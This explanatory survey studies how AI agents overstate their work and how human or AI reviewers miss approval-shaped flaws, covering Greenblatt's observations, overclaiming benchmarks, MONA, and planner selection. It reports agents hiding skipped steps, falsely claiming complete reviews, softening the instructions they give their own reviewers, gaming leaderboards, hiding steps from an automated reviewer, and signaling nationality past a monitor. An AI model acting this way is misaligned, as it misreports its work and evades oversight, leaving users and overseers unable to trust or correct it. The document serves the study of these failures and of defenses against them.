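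Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, especially when Greenblatt told it not to trust existing descriptions of the work. But write-ups sometimes convinced reviewers that a model had accomplished something it hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewers were looking for that exact kind of cheating. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews milder. Runs that cheated also tended to accomplish less and look better, so reviewers' ratings were a poor measure of progress. Anyone who runs several agents on a task and keeps the result a reviewer likes best may therefore select an inflated account over an honest one, even without further training.

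This is one researcher's experience with unusually hard tasks. Many were difficult to check, and agents often worked on them for long periods without supervision. Greenblatt expects fewer of these problems when people work closely with a model on ordinary programming. Greenblatt also couldn't always tell a misleading report from an honest mistake.

### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt suggests that the models have learned *apparent-success-seeking*, a general tendency to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. Poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training may have caused this. If graders rarely notice a skipped step, a model can score better by omitting it without saying so than by trying it and visibly failing. Greenblatt calls this explanation speculative and doesn't think the models are pursuing a coherent hidden goal.

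Suppose such a grader gives 1 point for work that seems complete, 0.4 for work with an admitted gap and 0 for work with a concealed gap that the grader catches. An agent that attempts the hard step succeeds with probability *p* and admits any failure, so its expected score is *p* + 0.4(1 − *p*). An agent that skips the step and conceals the gap has an expected score of 1 − *q*, where *q* is the chance of being caught. Concealment scores higher on average when *q* is below 0.6(1 − *p*). That threshold is 42% for an agent with a 30% chance of success and 6% for one with a 90% chance. Such grading would therefore reward concealment most on tasks that are near the limit of the model's ability and hard to check, which is where Greenblatt saw the most overselling.

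An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, interprets the same behavior as a reflex. The overselling continued even though Greenblatt plainly disliked it, and a model trying to please him should have adapted. If this reading is right, the errors could still be shaped by approval, since that depends on how they arose and not on what the model is now trying to achieve. But a reflex should be easier to guard against, because it wouldn't adjust to a new way of checking.

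In April 2026, Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for the future models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Greenblatt thought similar problems were very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

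### Evidence from later models

One measure of honesty in code summaries improved greatly within two months. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. This doesn't settle the forecasts, because a test that was hard for an older model may be easy for a newer one.

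Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. LessWrong user cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found strong signs of such awareness in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) provides less favorable evidence. The researchers asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service or to check a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was short enough for the model to take in all at once. The researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, then compared that report with a log of what the agent had read. They counted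 a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. They also planted defects in the files and recorded which ones the agents reported.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unread, claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unread, didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
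| Left files unread, admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |

Agents left files unread in 774 of the 1,140 runs and admitted it in only 152 of those. A reviewer who approved every review without an admitted gap would miss 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, and 63% of the approved reviews would be incomplete. The last row shows that poor work can come with an honest account. Agents that admitted leaving files unread missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

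Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It was about 75% for Fable 5, which had done very well on code summaries. More capable models in the same family were no less likely to produce misleading reports. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents led them to read more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete had misleading reports, depending on the model.

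Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and complicated because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The rates still show that misleading reports had not virtually disappeared by September, at least on long and tedious tasks.

Unsupported claims are also common in ordinary use. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the agents' own records, and 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support, though some of those claims may have been true. In a separate collection of 339 claims where the agent conceded the user's challenge, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Users needed another 4.3 messages on average to deal with such a problem.

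Some of the evidence from November concerns judgment that is hard to check. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that, in an exercise with scientific experts, Mythos 5.2 overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still includes advice for when the model ends its turn before finishing the work. Neither source measures how common misleading reports are. Greenblatt's year runs until April 2027, and so far the improvement is clearest on a fixed test and least clear on the difficult tasks the forecasts are about.

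### Training with a reward that ignores the report

Models can also learn to stay silent about failures when nobody grades what they say about them. Feng, Goodman and colleagues studied this with a number puzzle in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026). The model must combine four given numbers in an arithmetic expression that equals a target, and a program can check the answer exactly.

The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to report when its attempt had failed. They then used reinforcement learning to improve its puzzle solving, with a reward that depended only on the solution. They repeated this training 20 times, changing only random choices such as the order of the puzzles.

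| | Before reinforcement learning | Average of 20 runs afterward | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that the model admitted | 67.7% | 62.8% | 25.7–90.3% |
| Puzzles solved | – | – | 34.0–49.0% |

A reviewer who relied on the model's admissions would miss about 10% of failures with one trained copy and 74% with another, although the copies were similarly good at the puzzles. Sometimes a model that didn't admit a failure stopped without comment. In other cases it presented the wrong answer as correct, which happened in 9% to 28% of failures, depending on the run.

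Very small differences were enough to cause this spread. When the researchers kept the random choices fixed and only split the same calculations differently, which changes how the computer rounds numbers, disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, they restored one half-trained model ten times and continued training each copy with different random samples. The ten copies disclosed between 11% and 88% of their failures.

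Disclosure was above its starting level in ten of the 20 runs and below it in the other ten, so this training let disclosure drift rather than consistently teaching concealment. By the definitions used here, a failure to disclose that results from such drift is incidental even though training caused it, because nothing selected it for getting past a reviewer.

Feng and colleagues found the same kind of drift in a phrase unrelated to failure. When they taught the model to use "Thanks for the question" with no rule about when, the phrase's frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, 19 of 20 trained models still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

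The reward may still push slightly against admissions, because this kind of training makes everything in a failed attempt less likely, including any admission. In a pilot with three pairs of models, shielding the admission from this effect raised disclosure by 19 percentage points on average. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model on failed answers reliably made the runs more alike, which shielding did not. The penalty also made the small model somewhat worse at solving puzzles.

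These models are tiny compared with the ones Greenblatt used, and their reports are only about a sentence long. The experiment's main lesson for larger models is that a developer can't conclude from one training run that the reward caused a model to hide more failures, because another run with the same reward might have led it to hide fewer.

### Research agents competing for a score

Arcadia Impact's alignment team has logged how Claude agents do AI safety research by themselves. In each run, four to six agents worked on one task for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. A hidden test scored each finding, and the scores appeared on a leaderboard. The team also copied agents' conversations partway through and asked each copy what it was working on. Another model rated the answers and behavior on a scale from 0, for an agent working only to improve the measurement, to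 100, for an agent pursuing what the researcher really wanted.

In one run, the agents had to teach a model to associate certain features, such as red, dog and triangle. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The questioning revealed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had decided that the scores were mostly noise and had exploited the optimizer's curse by submitting more than ten near-duplicates in a row, hoping that one would get a lucky score.

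A run judged by a language model went worse. The agents' task was to gather evidence for a blog post, but after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. They kept resubmitting the same text to get a better score, even after the researchers asked them to return to proper research.

In the most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. They reached the top score almost immediately, so the score stopped being useful. They then devised harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. A repeat run went much the same way.

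With only three tasks, the team can't separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the task. The score-chasing was an error in the work, and the agents described it openly when asked. But the leaderboard didn't show it, and the agents' descriptions of their findings became harder to understand as the runs went on. A researcher who relied on either could easily have missed it.

### Why an account leaves out the error

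An agent may give a misleading account because it doesn't know what went wrong, because graders rewarded apparent success, or because it imitates the reports that people write, which may also pass over skipped steps. Feng and colleagues' results add drift as another possibility. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | If someone asks at once, before any new checks | During training |
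|---|---|---|
| Limited ability | The model is unaware of the gap | Disclosure improves as the model becomes more capable |
| Rewards for apparent success | The model often admits the gap | Disclosure falls if graders see only the report |
| Imitation of people's reports | The model often admits the gap | Overselling is present before any grading |
| Drift | Either | Disclosure rises in some runs and falls in others |

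When Greenblatt asked Opus whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically replied immediately that it hadn't, so it had this information, as it did in the case of the failed setup script. Limited ability better explains one of the cases in Yang and colleagues' collection. An agent said it had fixed a database so that the necessary tables would exist, but the user got the same errors as before. The agent had probably believed its own report, since it only found out when it examined its code again that the code discarded every command meant to create the tables.

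An admission is therefore most informative when the model makes it from memory. Researchers should also ask the same question about finished work, since a model that simply agrees with a suspicious user would admit to gaps that don't exist. The model's explanation of why it kept quiet is less informative, and Greenblatt thinks it probably adds little to what another AI could infer from reading the transcript.

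*AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, found nine final reports that the records contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but agents that were merely confused about what they had done should sometimes report failure after succeeding, so confusion alone wouldn't produce such a one-sided pattern. Either imitation or rewards for apparent success could produce it.

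Researchers could separate those two explanations by training some copies of one model with graders who see only the report, and other copies with graders who also see the log. They would need several runs of each because of drift. Smyth and colleagues did not test the effect of training, but they cite OpenAI's work on its o3 model. OpenAI attributed the model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and reduced those claims by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. That supports the explanation based on rewards. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of their incomplete reviews, so the remedy may not carry over to long tasks that are possible but tedious.

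Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training could cause false reports without ever rewarding one. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always finished them, "done" was always true, and the model may simply have learned to end every task by saying it. Harder training tasks might then have helped, but stricter graders would not have, because they would have had no false reports to catch.

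Whatever their cause, errors in an account are easier to check than many errors in the work, because the agent's actions leave a record. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records of the work. It found 60% of the unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them, and 87% when told to check for the specific kinds of error the researchers had seen before. With the more specific instructions, 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Such a check would expose the agent's false claim that it had verified 40,000 records. If the agent had truthfully reported that it checked only 100, the check would find nothing wrong, and someone would still have to look for the missing records.

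## Which kind of flaw a superhuman planner's plans would contain

None of the experiments described so far tested a planner that outperforms every human expert, so predicting the flaws in its plans requires reasoning as well as data. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published a detailed argument about AI agents that do safety research, and one part of it applies almost unchanged to planners.

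### Why reviewers might miss more errors in AI research

Bowkis and colleagues consider a program in which each generation of AI agents helps people assess the next. Agents and human researchers produce an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers release the new agents.

Much of this work consists of what they call *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and which people make systematic errors in judging. Recognizing a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people agree on the answer even if they can't write down the rules. Deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a larger one is both fuzzy and hard to supervise.

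Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers would find the mistakes in AI research harder to catch:

1. Developers optimize AI research for human approval more strongly than anyone optimizes human research, so its errors gather among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.
2. Agents make mistakes that people would not make and do not look for.
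3. Agents that share training data and internal parameters tend to make the same mistakes, so their studies are less independent than they seem.
4. Agents produce far more research, which makes links between studies harder to spot and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
5. Some solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

Shared mistakes can make it much more likely that every argument for a conclusion is wrong. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a new agent is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how AI agents work, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%.

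Only the optimization for approval produces approval-shaped errors. The other four reasons would apply even without any training on approval.

People who expect hidden mistakes can protect themselves by trusting AI research less. They might then change their minds no more after reading a thousand AI-written papers than after reading ten human ones, and the main harm would be wasted effort rather than false confidence. But to discount the papers correctly, they need to know how many errors they miss, and they can't estimate that well from the errors they catch if the missed ones are of a different kind.

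### The argument restated for planners

For planners, the argument from optimization has four premises:

1. Developers train the planner on reviewers' approval, or reviewers choose among its plans.
2. Reviewers miss flaws in ways that are regular enough to exploit.
3. Producing a sound plan is not an easier route to approval than producing one whose flaws reviewers miss.
4. What the planner learns carries over to new plans and new reviewers.

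If all four are true, reviewers will miss a larger share of the planner's flaws than of incidental errors. A *detection rate*, the share of flawed outputs that reviewers reject, will therefore be too high for the planner's plans if it was measured on incidental errors. This conclusion does not establish how many plans will be flawed.

### Whether developers optimize for approval

Developers can train a planner on human ratings, which are a common training signal, or on what happens when someone carries out its plans. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about AI systems, includes game-playing programs that learned from results. Libratus, a poker program, made oversized bets, and a program for the strategy game Diplomacy completely abandoned its home territory. Both strategies surprised expert players, whose approval was not used in the training.

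The rules of a game determine who won, but to judge a plan to rebuild a hospital, someone has to decide what to measure and when. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith points out that training on results that take years to arrive is slow and that such results can be scarce. Developers may therefore train the planner on people's opinions of its plans instead. Even if they train it entirely on outcomes, its users select for approval when they read ten plans and carry out the one they like best.

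### Whether reviewers' misses are regular enough to exploit

Yue and Vance's experiment suggests that a planner can't learn to exploit a judge's misses when they occur at random, but real judges tend to err in consistent ways. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a language model that judged code quality too leniently, giving one codebase four points out of five where a human expert gave two. An optimizer can exploit this kind of leniency because the errors are always in the same direction.

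The best objection is that reviewers will have help. *VeriPhy* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for physical flaws in the output of world models, which are AI systems that simulate scenes. With lessons drawn from flaws it had missed before, it found 375 of 502 flaws in new material, compared with 340 without the lessons. The format of a verdict can also matter. When the AI judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* had to write its reasons before its score, it matched human experts' scores exactly 51.9% of the time, up from 42.6%.

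Assistants can also check plans directly. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) compared four language models as judges of plans for agents that do physical tasks. One judge, DeepSeek-R1, was nearly always right when it flagged an error but missed about a third of the errors in plans written by people. The best pairing of a judge with a planner caught 90% of errors but also flagged some valid steps.

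These results suggest that exploitation is harder, but they don't refute the premise, because nobody had optimized the errors to get past the assistants. They are detection rates for incidental errors, and the argument is that such rates are too optimistic. Lessons from past misses also come only from flaws that somebody eventually noticed.

It is uncertain how far assistance can go. Bowkis and colleagues note that when a hard judgment is split into smaller ones, some may still be hard, and that existing methods have no good way to recombine uncertain answers whose errors are related. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AI systems debate the research. Experts reviewing a superhuman planner's plans might be in a similar position.

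### Whether sound plans are the easier route to approval

A superhuman planner might be so capable that doing the job properly is the easiest way to win approval. Greater ability would then reduce both visible and hidden flaws. If a planner is wrong 20% of the time and reviewers miss 30% of its errors, they would approve 6 flawed plans out of every 100. If a more capable planner is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers miss 90% of its errors, they would approve only 1.8 per 100. Users could therefore be much better off with the second planner, even though its errors are much harder to detect.

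But the detection rate stays the same only if ability reduces hidden flaws as fast as visible ones, and training on approval mainly rewards removing visible ones, as in the earlier example of filtering. Ability also doesn't guarantee that a model will keep using sound methods. The mathematics model that Kenton and colleagues trained on a judge's approval became less accurate on the kind of problem it had been able to solve.

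People will also give a better planner harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite results on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of cases. The evaluators knew that the tasks were impossible. If someone gives a superhuman planner an impossible task, perhaps no human will be able to tell that it is impossible.

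### Whether learned flaws carry over

The earlier experiments suggest that a style of presentation, or a habit of leaving things out, carries over to new tasks and new judges more readily than any particular falsehood does. If raters preferred short schedules, for example, a planner might learn to leave time for inspections out of every kind of plan.

However, new reviewers may not share the raters' preferences. An engineer who always starts with the inspection schedule would notice the omission. Reviewers from several professions, using checks that were not used in training, should therefore catch some of the flaws that reviewers who share those preferences would miss.

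Selection doesn't depend on anything carrying over, because the plan that reviewers overrate and choose is the plan they will use.

### Deliberate deception

None of the four premises requires the planner to deceive anyone on purpose, which would be a separate and harder problem. Carlsmith compares it to checking an employee's code, where a review thorough enough to catch any innocent bug might still miss one the employee had hidden. A deceptive planner could choose flaws that its particular reviewers were likely to miss, behave well whenever it recognized a test, and withhold good plans it was able to write. Approval-shaped errors come from past training or from the selection itself, so a check that was not used in either has a better chance of exposing them.

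### Five ways to arrive at a plan

Developers and users can arrive at a plan in different ways, and the premises fit some of them better than others.

| How the plan comes about | Flaws it favors | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The planner trained on approval of plans | Approval-shaped | A flaw that raters miss costs nothing in training and may make the plan look better |
| The planner trained on real or simulated outcomes | Incidental, but concentrated where the outcome measure or simulator is blind | Approval plays no part unless people rate the outcomes |
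| The planner trained on machine-checkable tasks | Incidental, mostly outside what the checks cover | Checks remove the errors they can detect, whether or not people would notice them |
| The planner never trained on approval, but reviewers choose from many plans | Approval-shaped | The winner is likely to be a plan that reviewers overrate |
| The planner revises its plan after each rejection | Approval-shaped, mainly through filtering | Revision stops when reviewers find nothing more to reject |

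### Approving whole plans or single steps

The premises describe training on approval of whole plans most directly. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose training on approval of single steps instead. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so a system can learn a long sequence of steps that ends in a high reward for reasons nobody understands. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. In state *s*, the two methods favor the action *a* with the highest value of:

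- ordinary reinforcement learning: *I*(*s*, *a*) + the expected sum of later rewards
- MONA: *I*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*)

Here *I* is the immediate reward and *A* is the overseer's approval, which must not depend on what actually happens next. A step that only prepares for a later trick earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks the step is useful.

In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming task, then wrote a program and was rewarded when it passed those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the task. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

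In another experiment, the model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, which the monitor rarely penalized. It described the finances of a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 more favorably when the teacher was Welsh than when they were English. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

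A planner trained with MONA could still win approval for a single step by making it look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent this and give flattery as an example. A plan that reviewers approve as a whole is also a single step, no matter how many stages it has. Developers would therefore have to divide planning into pieces that overseers can judge accurately. The remaining flaws would still be shaped by human approval, but each would have to fit within one piece, which should make it easier to find.

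The method may also make the planner less capable. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct.

### Training on outcomes

A planner trained on outcomes will tend to neglect whatever the outcome measure leaves out. If developers score factory plans by output in the first year, training doesn't reward the planner for providing for maintenance in the tenth. That flaw is incidental, because training didn't select it for getting past reviewers. Reviewers might still miss it if the plan is as unfamiliar as AlphaGo's move, because people who can't recognize an excellent strategy may not recognize a bad one either.

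The flaws become more like approval-shaped ones if developers also penalize everything a monitor catches, as in the loan experiment. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating bacteria with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant ones to multiply.

Rating outcomes instead of promises worked well for Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant, but Farquhar and colleagues argue against it for future superhuman systems. In a variation on the loan experiment, they based the approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model again learned to hint at nationality. Farquhar and colleagues would rather have overseers predict the consequences, and the announcement of *MONA* suggests that these predictions could draw on prediction markets or thousands of hours of research.

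Whether to reward plans based on the overseer's predictions or on outcomes depends on which errors are worse. Using predictions preserves the overseer's misjudgments, while using outcomes rewards any strategy that produces a good measurement. Outcomes seem better for a purchase, because the result is easy to observe and a strategy too complicated to understand can't easily harm the customer. Farquhar and colleagues' case for predictions is stronger when a plan could alter the measurement.

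### Training on tasks a machine can check

Automatic checks can support quite ambitious work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to correct ten faults in small language models, such as sycophancy and deception, and used benchmarks to score every method. For each fault, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Experienced human researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and taking the highest of about 150 agent results makes the agents' best method look better than it was.

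Chen and colleagues consider this work safer to automate than the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because fixed benchmarks measure success. But they detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark. A few hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code. These agents were trying to influence approval, even though no person was rating their work.

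Most plans will include parts that no machine can check. Developers might train a planner on checkable tasks and rely on its ability carrying over to the rest. Its remaining flaws would then be mostly incidental. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't confirm that the ability has carried over unless they can evaluate the parts machines can't check. Carlsmith suggests looking for indirect evidence. If training on easy physics problems also improves results on moderately hard ones, it may do the same on problems too hard to grade. This works best when the grading is reliable, because if people graded both sets by how convincing the solutions looked, a model that had learned to be convincing would also pass.

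### Choosing from many plans

Some of the most direct evidence about planners comes from *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), which studied simulated robots whose planners never trained on approval. At each moment, the planner generated 256 candidate sequences of movements, all variations on a policy copied from demonstrations. A scorer trained on human comparisons rated the candidates, and the planner combined them, giving higher-scoring ones more weight. In a "hard" search, nearly all the weight went to the top candidates.

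One task was to open a drawer. One of the researchers chose the better clip in each of 300 pairs of short clips, without knowing the true scores. A scorer trained on these choices matched the person's choice in 97% of comparisons not used in its training. Without any search, the copied policy opened the drawer in all ten attempts. With a hard search guided by the scorer, the robot failed in all 20 attempts, and its true score fell from 898 to 216. In a recorded attempt, the arm pulled about ten centimeters short of the handle. A hard search using the true score succeeded every time, so the search method didn't cause the failures.

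The person had marked 55 of the 300 pairs as too close to call. Hard search opened the drawer in six of ten attempts when the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by their true scores, but never when they corrected only the pairs the person had decided. A search produces many good-looking candidates that differ only slightly, so close cases have to be ranked correctly too.

This resembles the problem with detection rates measured on incidental errors. Another scorer got 88% of ordinary comparisons right, but its ratings of the planner's own candidates correlated at only 0.07 with their true scores. Bakshi and Bose conclude that developers can test a scorer reliably only on the candidates it will rate.

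They also prove how much a choice can be guaranteed to help. Let *G* be the gain in rating from making the choice and *σ* the standard deviation of the rating errors across the candidates. The true gain is at least

*G* − *σs*,

where *s* measures how far the choice departs from picking at random. For someone who takes the single top-rated plan out of *N*, *s* is √(*N* − 1).

If ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, the best of 16 plans has an average rating 1.77 above the mean, and *s* is 3.87. A gain is guaranteed only if *σ* is below 0.46. For the best of 256 plans, the limit falls to 0.18. Choosing from more plans therefore requires more accurate ratings to guarantee a gain. These limits assume the worst case, in which the errors favor the chosen plan as much as possible, and ordinary errors do less damage.

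Choosing from more candidates sometimes improved the result. When a scorer trained on 500 artificial comparisons picked from 16 actions, the result was worse than taking a single candidate, but a scorer trained on 2,000 comparisons beat a single candidate however many it chose from. On a window-opening task, searching helped with every scorer the researchers tried. On the drawer task, the best remedy was to use half of the 500 comparisons on the planner's own attempts, which raised the average true score under hard search from 504 to 834.

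The tasks were simple, the scorers were small, and only two people provided the human comparisons for the drawer. Still, reviewers could apply the same remedy by running a slower, independent check on a random sample of the plans they are about to approve and using the results to measure their detection rate.

### Revising a plan until reviewers approve it

Repeated revision can produce flaws shaped by human approval even within a single project. Suppose a draft has one visible flaw and one hidden flaw. In each round, reviewers have a 90% chance of noticing the visible flaw and a 10% chance of noticing the hidden one. The planner fully fixes whatever they notice, and they approve the first version in which they notice nothing. The approved plan still has the visible flaw 9% of the time and the hidden flaw 82% of the time.

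These revisions have improved the plan but also removed most of the flaws that a similar reviewer could find later. The result is worse if the planner sometimes hides a flaw instead of repairing it. If it hides one in three of the visible flaws that reviewers notice, the approved plan contains 1.09 hidden flaws on average, slightly more than the draft did. A final review by someone who has not seen the earlier versions and uses different checks can reduce this risk.

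The planner also learns from each objection what its reviewers look for. If developers train the planner on these objections, the revision process also trains it on reviewers' approval.

### Which parts of a plan people can evaluate

Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it. "Number-go-up" work has a clear measure of success, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In "normal science", people have to judge experiments and theories, but new data and mathematics help to settle disagreements. They evaluate "conceptual research", which includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future, mostly by thinking about the arguments.

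Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two kinds, including the many parts of AI safety research that resemble normal science, because people have a good record of evaluating such work. Automated researchers could then help develop better ways to evaluate conceptual research. Carlsmith also expects companies to work hard on evaluation, since they need it to automate other valuable work.

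Bowkis and colleagues are less confident about the boundary between these kinds of research. Even a routine experiment requires deciding which behavior to look for and how to interpret it, and mistakes in those decisions can affect a much larger conclusion. A benchmark can also have hidden flaws, especially if an AI agent designed it, and every later study that relies on the benchmark will inherit them.

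Many plans combine all three kinds of work. A plan for a vaccination campaign might propose a dose that a trial can test, a theory of how the virus will evolve that new data can correct, and a prediction of how people will react to a mandate in ten years. Human approval would be the main evidence for the prediction. If developers trained the planner on all the available evidence, its approval-shaped flaws would tend to be concentrated in the predictions and arguments, even if trials and data had removed most flaws from the rest of the plan.

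### Honest mistakes

A rival view in online discussions of automated safety research is that honest mistakes could be more dangerous than apparent-success-seeking because they attract less attention. People can often notice apparent-success-seeking because it also occurs on easy tasks, whereas a well-meaning system that isn't good enough at a hard task may produce a solution that looks right both to people and to itself.

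Such mistakes can escape reviewers even if the planner was never trained on approval, because a careful planner checks its own work. Suppose it drafts 100 flawed plans, half with obvious flaws and half with subtle ones. Reviewers would catch 80% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, so they would miss half overall. But the planner first repairs 90% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones, so reviewers see only 5 plans with obvious flaws and 40 with subtle ones. They miss 33 of these 45, or 73%, so a detection rate measured on unchecked drafts would be far too high for the checked plans. Fewer flawed plans get through than before, and the remaining flaws are incidental because the planner was checking for correctness, not for what reviewers would notice.

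This depends on the planner and its reviewers finding the same flaws hard to see. If a superhuman planner tends to miss different flaws than people do, human review will be more useful than the example suggests. The evidence that language models and people share some reasoning mistakes comes from much weaker systems.

The rival view is most persuasive about what happens after developers have dealt with overselling. Comparing an agent's report with its actions can expose a false claim of success, but not an honest mistake, because the report and the actions still match. If the planner behaves better on easy tasks, people may also trust it on hard ones before it has improved at them. Removing the reward for convincing errors would not correct honest mistakes. For that, developers need a more capable planner or a check that doesn't miss the same errors.
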